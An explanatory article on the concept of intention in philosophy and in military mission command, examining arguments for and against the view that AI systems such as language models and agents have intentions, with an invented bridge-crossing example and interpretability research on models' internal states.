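# Intent in AI systems and in military command: whether machines have it, and how a commander can convey it

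## What intent means in a mind and in a military order

In the philosophy of mind, an intent, or intention, is a state that settles what an agent will do and guides its action towards a goal. In military doctrine, a commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, what the force must do and the situation it should produce by the end. Subordinates rely on this statement when the plan fails. Both meanings bear on how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI).

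Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they choose how. The method developed among people, who have intentions of their own and can take on someone else's. Armed forces are now putting machines that learn their behaviour from data in the subordinate's role. This raises the questions of whether such a machine has intentions of its own, and whether a commander can give it a purpose to act on when nobody, including its builders, fully understands how it works. The two answers can differ, since a soldier with firm intentions may misread an order, and a mousetrap does what its owner wants without having any intentions.

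### Intention as a state of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with three uses of the word. An officer can intend to cross a river tomorrow. She can check the boats with the intention of crossing. And she can untie the rope intentionally. Most philosophers now explain all three through a single mental state, the one she is in once she has decided to cross. A minority, following the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, reject the need for such a state. They hold that someone who intends to cross is already in the process of crossing, however little she has done so far. This view has trouble explaining plans that need no preparation, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. The definition above follows the majority view.

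Intending to do something involves a commitment to act, which even the strongest desire need not carry. A sentry may want to desert more than he wants anything else and still never decide to do it. He can also reasonably want to spend the same leave at the coast and in the mountains, but he would be irrational to intend both while knowing that he could manage only one.

Belief and intention also go wrong in different ways. If the officer believes that her company will be across by noon and it is not, her belief was false. If she intends to have it across by noon and fails, though she had all her facts right, then in Anscombe's words "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". She also bases the belief that she will cross on evidence, and the intention to cross on what crossing would achieve.

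Philosophers dispute whether intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. Paul Grice observed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, which makes sense if intending includes that belief. Donald Davidson countered with the case of a man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes. The man may be making all ten intentionally, though he knows only that he is trying.

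The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory (1987) is the best-known account of what intention adds to desire and belief. He had already argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do. Suppose a driver decides on Monday to take a load to the coast on Friday. Her decision leaves most of the details open, but because she has settled on going, she looks for fuel and a route during the week. She turns down another job for Friday because she could not do both, and she does not reconsider each morning whether to go.

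Bratman turns these habits into demands on a rational planner, set out in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Her intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. If she intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, she should intend the means or give up the end. She should also not reopen settled questions too easily. Bratman originally defended these demands on practical grounds, arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. They can decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think and carry through projects that take months, and other people can plan around them. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, describes a view along these lines as dominant among philosophers.

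Davidson had come to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. One of Bratman's objections was that people can choose between options when they know that neither is better. A driver facing two equally good roads still has to take one, and when she picks one she forms an intention without changing her opinion of the roads.

Some philosophers think the planning theory includes more than it needs to. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. Others call the demand for coherence a myth and hold that a person only ever has reasons for doing one thing or another. The disagreement affects what a machine would need to be credited with intentions. On the desire-belief view, it would need something that works as a goal and something that works as information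 about how to reach it. On Bratman's view, it would also have to commit itself to a plan and reason from it. He defines intention by its role in planning, which leaves open whether something other than a person could have intentions.

An action is intentional only if the intention produces it in the right way, whatever an intention consists of. Philosophers give the example of a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as "the right way".

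### Direct intent, oblique intent and intentionality

An agent has direct intent when it acts in order to bring about a result, either as an end or as a means. Oblique intent is acting with the knowledge that a result is almost certain, without aiming at it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Both may expect the same number of deaths with the same certainty. The terror bomber has direct intent because the deaths are his means. His plan would fail if the town were empty, but the tactical bomber's plan would be unaffected. Many people conclude that terror bombing is wrong in cases where tactical bombing is permissible, even with equal casualties.

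Everyday speech does not clearly separate doing something intentionally from intending it. Anscombe imagined a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. Many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally, although he intended only to pump water and did not want the harm. Someone could therefore accept that "the machine did it intentionally" but reject the claim that "the machine intended it".

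Intentionality is different from intent. Philosophers use the word to mean being about something. A belief about a bridge has intentionality, and so does a map of the bridge, even though a map has no intentions. Intentions also have intentionality, because they represent things the agent could bring about. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, notes in an online summary that a person can admire a plan without any practical commitment to carrying it out. The admirer and the planner have the same plan in mind, but only the planner has an intention. So a researcher who finds states in an AI system that are about bridges has found intentionality, but still has to show that the system intends to do anything with a bridge.

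### Mission command from the Prussian army to the present

Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He held that no commander could plan with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, because every major battle created a new situation. He therefore wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, name the main objective and the specific missions, and leave tactical detail to the people on the spot. Germans called this method *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), and the army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on mission command, gives Moltke a prominent place.

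Technology also favoured the Prussian method. The article *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes the method mainly to nineteenth-century inventions, which let armies move so fast and over such distances that one person could no longer direct a battle from the centre.

Mission command has more mixed origins in the U.S. Army. A 1905 Army regulation already directed officers to stress the object of an order and leave open the means. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes how later generations chose different battles as models, from German defensive fighting on the Eastern Front to the American "thunder run" into Baghdad in 2003. Interest revived after Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control had failed to keep pace with events. General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American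 officer, published a white paper on mission command in 2012. For a while the Army used the term for a staff function and a set of computer systems as well as for the philosophy. It admitted that this had caused confusion in a press release, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, and simplified the term in its 2019 manual.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, count the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the countries that espouse mission command, and NATO has made it the command philosophy of the whole alliance. Practice varies a good deal among them. Under mission command, only the intent should come from the top. But NATO's formula, "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", can be read to mean that headquarters makes the plan and subordinates carry it out. *The Impact Of Artificial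 Intelligence* objects that soldiers under the Russian army's rigid "detailed command" also carry out their orders locally, so on that reading mission command would be no different.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, compared the German practice to a contract. The subordinate agrees to make his actions serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom to choose how.

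### The parts of a commander's intent, and an order to hold a bridge

In American doctrine, a commander's intent may have three parts. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation and ties it to what the higher commander is trying to do. Key tasks are the activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state, such as taking control of ground. The end state is the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. Australian doctrine has "method" in place of key tasks.

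The U.S. Army wants all this in about a paragraph, short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember without the written order. Commanders prepare it themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, recalled that he never wrote a complete operation order during the war but always drafted the paragraph on intention. Many commanders struggle to write one that others can plan from, according to an article in the Small Wars Journal.

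Take an invented case. A captain has to get a convoy of ammunition and medical supplies across a river to a battalion that will run out of both in the morning. She sends a lieutenant ahead with his platoon to hold the bridge on the convoy's route, and gives him this intent:

- **Purpose:** the battalion on the far bank can keep fighting and treat its wounded tomorrow.
- **Key tasks:** hold the bridge, keep the approach road open, and guide the convoy over.
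- **End state:** the whole convoy is on the far bank by dawn, and the platoon is fit to move on with it.

At two in the morning enemy shells bring the bridge down.

Suppose the captain had told the lieutenant only to hold the bridge until dawn. He would not know from that order what the bridge was for. He might keep guarding its broken ends, or report that his task had become impossible and wait for another. Neither response would be disobedient or stupid. A lieutenant who knows the purpose can see that the bridge was a means to it. He sends scouts along the bank to find a ford or a second bridge, turns the convoy towards it, and tells the captain as soon as he can reach her.

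Like Bratman's planner when a road closes, the lieutenant keeps the end, drops the means that has failed and looks for another. He got that end from the captain. A commander's intent is a public statement of part of what she intends, in a form that lets someone else plan from it. The other distinctions also apply. If the way to the ford lies through a field of young wheat and the lieutenant sends forty trucks across, he has direct intent to reach the river and oblique intent to ruin the crop.

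An order like the captain's fuller one is called a mission order. The U.S. Army treats this as a technique for writing orders, not a separate type of order. A mission order covers who, what, when, where and why, with most emphasis on why, and leaves the how to the subordinate. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could get. Grant told Sherman he would leave him "free to execute it in your own way".

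The lieutenant's search for a ford is an example of disciplined initiative, the freedom to depart from the plan while staying within the commander's intent. American doctrine makes it a duty. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer fits the situation, and then they must act to achieve the intent. The lieutenant has to ask whether a new crossing would further the captain's purpose, and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. It might not if another unit plans to shell the ford at four o'clock. If he has time, he should radio the captain first. If he cannot reach her, or the chance is about to pass, he should act.

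The commander delegates authority to the captain but keeps responsibility, and he remains answerable for how he uses the freedom she gave him. Some operations allow less freedom. The landing phase of an air assault, for example, needs exact timing between units, so commanders keep tighter control.

The U.S. Army cites the invasion of Sicily in July 1943 as an example of initiative. High winds scattered the American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Without waiting to regroup, small groups of them cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy positions. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The case shows that soldiers can still serve a purpose after their plan has failed, but an army naturally picks examples that ended well, and one success doesn't show how often initiative fails.

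None of this works if the subordinate has misunderstood the order, so armies use back briefs to check. In a back brief, the subordinate explains to the commander how he means to accomplish the mission, so that she can clarify her intent and catch problems in the plan. The handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, from the U.S. Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, distinguishes this from a confirmation brief, held immediately after the order. An older Army newsletter, *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, lists what a confirmation brief covers: the commander's intent as the subordinate understands it, his own task and purpose, and how his mission relates to those of other units. The back brief comes later, when he has had time to complete a plan and can talk it through from start to finish. "Back brief" is also used more loosely to cover both, meaning any restatement of the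 order and the plan that lets a commander catch a misunderstanding.

Sherman's reply to Grant served as a written back brief. He sent his plan of operations and restated its purpose in his own words, saying he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. If the lieutenant's back brief covers only trenches and fields of fire and never mentions the convoy, the captain learns before dark that the lieutenant has mistaken the task for the purpose. This check works only if the lieutenant's words are a fair guide to what he will do.

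### How a machine gets its behaviour from training

A machine in the lieutenant's place would probably owe its behaviour to machine learning rather than to rules its builders wrote about rivers and bridges. The builders set up a neural network, a program whose output depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. They also choose training examples and an objective, which is the quantity the network must do well on, such as correct guesses of the next word in a text or points in a simulated mission. The training software runs the network on an example, measures how far the result falls short of the objective, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After many repetitions, the builders have a very long list of numbers that makes the network perform well.

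The builders can look at every number on the list and still not know what the machine will do. No single number stands for a rule such as "guard the bridge", because each number affects many behaviours and each behaviour depends on a great many numbers. The builders can test the machine, but a test covers only the situations that the testers thought of. If the bridge stayed up in every training mission, holding the bridge and getting the convoy across would have earned the same score each time, so the training would not have favoured either goal. The builders might not find out which goal the machine had learned until a bridge fell in a real mission.

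The captain could tell the machine the purpose in plain English, as she told the lieutenant, and modern language models handle such sentences fluently. But Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warns that people cannot assume these models capture the meaning of words as humans do, and this affects what we can sensibly ask of them.

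## The view that AI systems have no intent

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that today's AI systems have no intent, however purposeful their behaviour looks. They give different reasons, and some of their arguments rule out less than they seem to.

### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

An intention is about something, as the lieutenant's intention to hold a bridge is about the bridge, so a machine whose internal states are not about anything cannot have intentions. The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known case that computers are such machines. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He does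 everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding or for intentionality of any kind.

People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle explains that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we talk about them as if the purposes were theirs. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, meaning that a thing is about something only because people use or interpret it that way, as they do a map of a bridge. A state with intrinsic intentionality, such as the lieutenant's belief about the bridge, is about something regardless of how anyone else interprets it. According to Routledge's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle extended the idea to language, where the meaning of words depends on the intrinsic intentionality of minds and brains.

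Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that a machine can have a mind. He left open whether other materials could do what the brain does, and denied only that a program alone could do it.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him does either, which the critics dispute.

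Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, which is closer to what an army would use. Searle replied by imagining the man from his Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. Searle wrote that the robot is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". If Searle is right, connecting a language model to sensors and vehicles would not give it intentions.

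It is hard to see how anyone could check Searle's view. He granted that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he thought they should stop once they learned that it ran on a program, so behaviour cannot settle the question. He also did not say which properties of brain tissue produce intentionality, which leaves nothing definite to look for inside a machine. He credited dogs and apes with intentionality because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because their bodies resemble ours, but neither reason provides a test for machines. Asked how he knew that other people had minds, he said the issue was what we attribute to them, not how we know. That is a fair answer about what intentionality is, but it means that his denial rests on the Chinese room thought experiment, and someone who doesn't share his reaction to it has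 little other reason to accept the denial.

### Keshet's argument from responsibility

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's distinction to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, is mainly concerned with moral responsibility. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
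2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard actions as their own.
5. Transformers are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet supports the link between responsibility and commitment by contrasting a liar with someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure. Only the liar has committed himself to a course of action and has to answer for it. Commitment in turn requires a point of view. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has taken on, can recognise later whether she kept it, and can admit it if she did not. Keshet's notion of free will is fairly modest. It requires only that the agent act for reasons and treat the action as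 hers, not that the action be uncaused.

These requirements for responsibility are stricter than those for intention. Searle credits dogs with intentional states, and few people hold dogs morally responsible. A machine could likewise fail Keshet's test for responsibility and still intend to do things. Only his claim that transformers lack intrinsic intentionality would rule out intentions.

He bases that claim on how the systems work. At each step, the network gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

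*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "north", with a score of 2, and "south", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "north" has a probability of about 73 percent. At 0.5 it has about 88 percent. The software can draw at random according to these probabilities, restrict the draw to the likeliest tokens, or always take the top one.

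A model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Keshet points out that this is not choice, because a random draw makes the result unpredictable without giving it an author. He is right, but the view that machines have intentions doesn't depend on treating randomness as choice. The software can always take the top token, and the dispute would remain. Randomness also doesn't show that nothing was chosen. Bratman's driver picks arbitrarily between two equally good roads and still forms an intention, because she goes on to plan around it. Once the software has drawn "north", that word also stays in the text and affects every later step. Whether this is enough like a commitment depends on what happens after the draw.

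Keshet claims more broadly that the operation of these models is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data". In principle, someone could describe a brain this way too. Given the brain's present state and the signals from the senses, each pattern of signals to the muscles has some probability, which experience has shaped. Nobody could write out the full description, but even a complete one would not show that the person intends nothing. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he cannot treat every system with such a description as mindless.

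*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the general mistake people make when they conclude that a system lacks some capacity simply because its workings can be described as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. To support that conclusion, they would also have to show that a system fitting the description could not have the capacity. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that the phrase "next-token prediction" does not explain how a model arrives at a suitable token, which is what users want.

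Keshet also draws evidence from how the models are trained. The network learns to continue human text, and at each point the training software supplies the real preceding words. The objective measures only how well the network matches patterns of language, not truth or understanding. Keshet also argues that a model trained only on text connects tokens only with other tokens, not with the things they stand for. He cites studies of models that also take in images or sound, which found that the models still relied mainly on text and described things that were not there.

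This account of training covers only the first stage. Developers usually then have the model produce its own answers and adjust it according to how those answers score, which can depend on whether a piece of software ran or a simulated mission succeeded. This training favours whatever internal states bring about the result. Its objective is no longer just to match text, though this does not prove that the machine aims at the result. The evidence about images and sound is also a matter of degree, since a vehicle that steers by its camera ties its internal states to a riverbank more closely than a chatbot does. Better systems would weaken Keshet's point further but would not affect Searle's argument about the robot.

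Keshet also argues that a transformer cannot take a stand on what it produces. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he thinks it has no way to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that infer from uneven performance that a system lacks an ability. They accept that the inference can be reasonable. If a student does well only on his own tutor's arithmetic tests, the tutor should suspect that he has memorised the answers. But failures can have other causes. Language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, which Grzankowski and colleagues compare to a problem of perception. People also contradict themselves about promises, and we don't conclude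 that they have no commitments. A better test would be whether a system sticks to a commitment throughout a single task.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and some systems compare several candidate answers before settling on one. Keshet regards this as further statistical selection, because the model does not recognise reasons as reasons. Functionalists would object that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a state that plays the role of a reason is a reason. Keshet replies that playing the role does not make a state meaningful to the system itself. Daniel Dennett proposes crediting a system with beliefs when doing so predicts its behaviour, which Keshet dismisses as merely practical. Both replies depend on Searle's distinction and give no new reason to accept it.

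### The argument from communicative intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes the bat is an animal, but everyone around her can see a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention, rather than her listeners' interpretation, seems to have fixed the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, since any string of sounds or marks could mean something else in some other possible language. The speaker's intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads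 her to say the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a language model has no intent comparable to a human writer's. Software splits text into common chunks, called tokens, and replaces each with a number, so "bat" is encoded the same way whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The model then learns in training which tokens tend to go together. The same type of network can learn from images or protein data, and they doubt that anything inside a language model records that its numbers stand for words. They write that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token.

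Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an AI system's answers seem to make sense because readers supply the meaning. They compare the answers to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out Sita's sentence. A passer-by reads the trail as English, but the ant has not said anything. They call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz meaning", and they accept that people can learn true things by supplying it.

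The point about "bat" holds only for the first step inside the network. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the network's internal state for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also suggest that models cannot interpret other people's communicative intentions, but *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides evidence against this. Kwon used a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies information in a network's internal states. In six models from four families, the probe could detect whether someone sharing a piece of work wanted recognition or an evaluation, and it did not depend on surface wording. But three of the six models failed to act on this information by default, for example by criticising the code when a person only wanted to share a finished project. However, a model could carry information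 about a user's intention without intending anything itself.

The other premise, that language has meaning only if its producer has communicative intentions, is also disputed. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots lack such intentions but maintains that their sentences have meaning. Some philosophers argue that a word's history of use can supply its meaning. A student who picks up the name of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website can use it to talk about him even if everything she believes about him is false, and perhaps a model picks up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor, so borrowing a name's meaning requires an intention to keep using it as others do.

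Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns speech more than action. On Paul Grice's influential account, someone who communicates intends to affect what the listener thinks by getting her to recognise that intention. A dog digging for a bone has no such intention, but it may well intend to get the bone. A machine could likewise lack communicative intentions and still intend to find a crossing. The reverse is also possible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a theory on which a model's words really are about the world, and notes that this would not show that the model does anything intentionally. It concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency in these systems, which is easier to defend than the claim that they could not have any.

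Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also denies that models have communicative intentions, although he is willing to attribute beliefs to a system whenever this helps predict its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac's wedding, including where a fan should go to visit the town where he married. The answers were what one would expect from someone who believed that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. But Frankish found no reason to think that the model wanted to inform or advise anyone. He argues that our desires come from our needs, and that a language model has no needs. The only goal he attributes to it is to play a "chat game" of producing suitable replies. He therefore calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

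Frankish also credits a chess computer, which has no needs either, with a desire to play chess, so a system can have a goal without having needs. He credits people with goals beyond playing the chat game because their speech is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour. A machine that sends out scouts and redirects trucks has some of that pattern. By Frankish's method, the simplest way to predict its behaviour might be to credit it with the goal of getting the trucks across.

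### Shanahan's caution and systems that act

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London is mainly concerned with how people talk about AI, though he is often counted among those who deny that it has intent. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urges care with words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks", and his reasons apply equally to "intends". In his example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. Bob knows that a person is asking and what she wants to find out, and he means to tell her. A simple chatbot gives the same answer because those words are likely to come next, and Shanahan finds no communicative intent in it. He doesn't mind people saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, since nobody tries to reason with the phone as a result, but people can forget that they are using shorthand when they talk about a fluent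 chatbot.

Shanahan separates the bare language model, which only turns text into probabilities, from the larger system that uses it. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the bare model has beliefs about the world. The question makes sense for the whole system, though for a simple chatbot his answer is still no. He is also cautious about SayCan, an early robot system in which a language model suggested steps, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. He doesn't think training on human feedback changes much, because he sees the result as a slightly skewed model of human text. That description fits training in which people rate answers, but less well training in which the score depends on whether a task succeeded.

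Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that he had been asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not claiming that these systems are "just" predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that change what they do after finding something out. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water. If it gains vision, the ability to run code or a robot body, using the word gradually requires less caution.

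By this standard, arguments about a bare text predictor do not automatically apply to an agent, a system that combines a language model with memory and tools and works through long tasks. An agent that finds one ford too deep can record the fact and try the next. The network inside it still produces probabilities, but the system changes what it does in response to what it finds. For Searle this would make no difference. Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models and to models that handle images or sound, but he does not examine what memory and tools add. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that little evidence is available on how such additions affect questions about understanding and other mental states.

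### What denial implies for command

If AI systems have no intent, a machine sent to hold the captain's bridge is a tool, and only the people involved have intentions. Suppose the bridge falls and the machine keeps guarding the broken ends. The machine never adopted a purpose, so it did not misread the captain's. The people who built, chose and instructed it failed to make it do anything else. Likewise, a targeting model that marks the wrong building has intended nothing. Keshet therefore leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

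If a machine has no intent, the captain could not make Boyd's contract with it, because it could not agree to serve her intent in return for freedom of method. She would have to treat its restatement of her order as an instrument reading. However fluent the restatement was, she could rely on it only if tests had shown that the machine's restatements match what it then does.

A tool can also reflect the purposes of several people. The builders may have rewarded the machine for holding bridges, while the captain wants to get her convoy across the river. Even if she is certain that the machine is a tool and intends nothing, she still has to find out which purpose it will serve before she sends it.

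## The view that some AI systems have states that work like intentions

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what brings it about, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. A clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal, because anything that keeps and shows the time is a clock. On this view, a state inside a machine is likewise an intention if it does what an intention does in a person, whatever the machine is made of and whether or not it feels anything. Searle disagreed, holding that running a program is never enough for a mind.

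Suppose the lieutenant intends to find a ford. He may feel urgency. His intention also makes him send out scouts, keeps him from settling down for the night, and lapses once the trucks are across. A functionalist defines the intention by these effects and leaves out the feeling. People don't feel most of their intentions most of the time. Someone who intends to retire at sixty-five, for example, still intends to while asleep. This is a reason to doubt some people's objection that nothing without feelings can intend anything, though no experiment on a model's internal workings could refute it.

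Functionalism tells researchers what to look for, but doesn't show by itself that any machine has intentions. Researchers who follow Sinhababu need to find only a desire and a belief, while those who follow Bratman also need to find commitment to a plan. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the wider debate as starkly polarised, with no agreement on how to settle it. They trace this partly to unstated assumptions about meaning and the mind, which determine what each researcher accepts as evidence. They also argue that researchers often have to study the finished model as well as its design and training. The case for intention-like states relies on experiments on finished models.

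### Goldstein and Levinstein's two-part case

To have beliefs, desires and intentions, a system needs internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines whether language models have both.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet them all:

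- The state carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- The system reasons with it in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It came about through a process of selection, as evolution selects traits.

Much of the evidence offered for this view comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never given a board or the rules, yet it usually produced legal moves. It played equally well in games that began with openings it could not have memorised, because researchers had left a quarter of the possible openings out of its training. The researchers also trained probes to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Because a probe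 might find information that the model never uses, the researchers then edited the internal record of the board, and the model's moves changed to suit the edited board.

For the condition about structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with GPT-3, an early large language model. After seeing a few examples of north and east on a grid of numbers, the model could also identify south and west, which suggests that it had learned how the four directions relate. They count training as selection because it keeps the settings that reduce the model's errors.

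They also reply to the worry that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both. An indirect connection can therefore be enough for representation, and a model's states are connected to cats through text that people wrote about cats.

Some of the evidence is less favourable. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on a patchwork of narrow rules, and a model that has learned that A is B may fail to recognise that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representations in these models may be very complicated and depend heavily on context, but they still conclude that the models have them.

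Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action weaker. Wanting something involves being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They ask whether a chatbot's answers are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. A bare language model can only produce text, which leaves it few ways to pursue a goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form the right kind of plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein write that "the data is not decisive".

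### Williams's five marks of intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for states that resemble intentions in particular. In an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*, he explains five marks that philosophers associate with intention, drawing heavily on Bratman:

- Directive function. An intention should bring the world into line with it, whereas a belief should fit the world as it is.
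- Range in time. People can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Range in abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact movement, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves almost everything open.
- Commitment. An intention settles what to do and holds unless there is good reason to reopen it.
- A role in planning. An intention prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting plans.

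Williams doesn't offer this list as a definition. A state can have each property on it to a greater or lesser degree, so he doubts that the question of whether models have intentions must have a clear yes or no answer. He compares two kinds of internal state with the list.

One kind is the function vector. Someone who reads the pairs rich/poor, young/old and big/small, and then the word "up", will probably notice that each pair consists of opposites and continue with "down". Language models can do this too, and Eric Todd and colleagues investigated how. They looked for the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, that mattered most to the task. They averaged each head's output over many examples and added the averages together to get a list of numbers, the function vector for opposites. When they inserted it while a model was processing the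 word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare". They found other vectors for translating English into Spanish and for naming a country's capital.

The other kind is the output feature, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described in 2025. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that seems to stand for something, and an output feature makes a particular output more likely. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the feature had influenced the middle of the line as well as its last word.

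Williams's assessment comes out roughly as follows:

| Mark | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Mostly present | Mostly present |
| Range in time | Present, over short stretches of text | Present, over short stretches of text |
| Range in abstraction | Present | Present |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Role in planning | Little evidence either way | Fairly strong |

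Both kinds of state score well on directive function because they cause the behaviour they stand for. Williams has two reservations. Some philosophers say that a thing has a function only if it exists because of what it does, as hearts exist because they pump blood. A model first learns by predicting human text, so a state that now directs its writing might be a side effect of that learning. Later training on the model's own answers could give the state a function in the stricter sense, so the verdict may differ between models. Williams also points out that a model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. A state active during this stage isn't producing output yet, and its role may be closer to describing the prompt.

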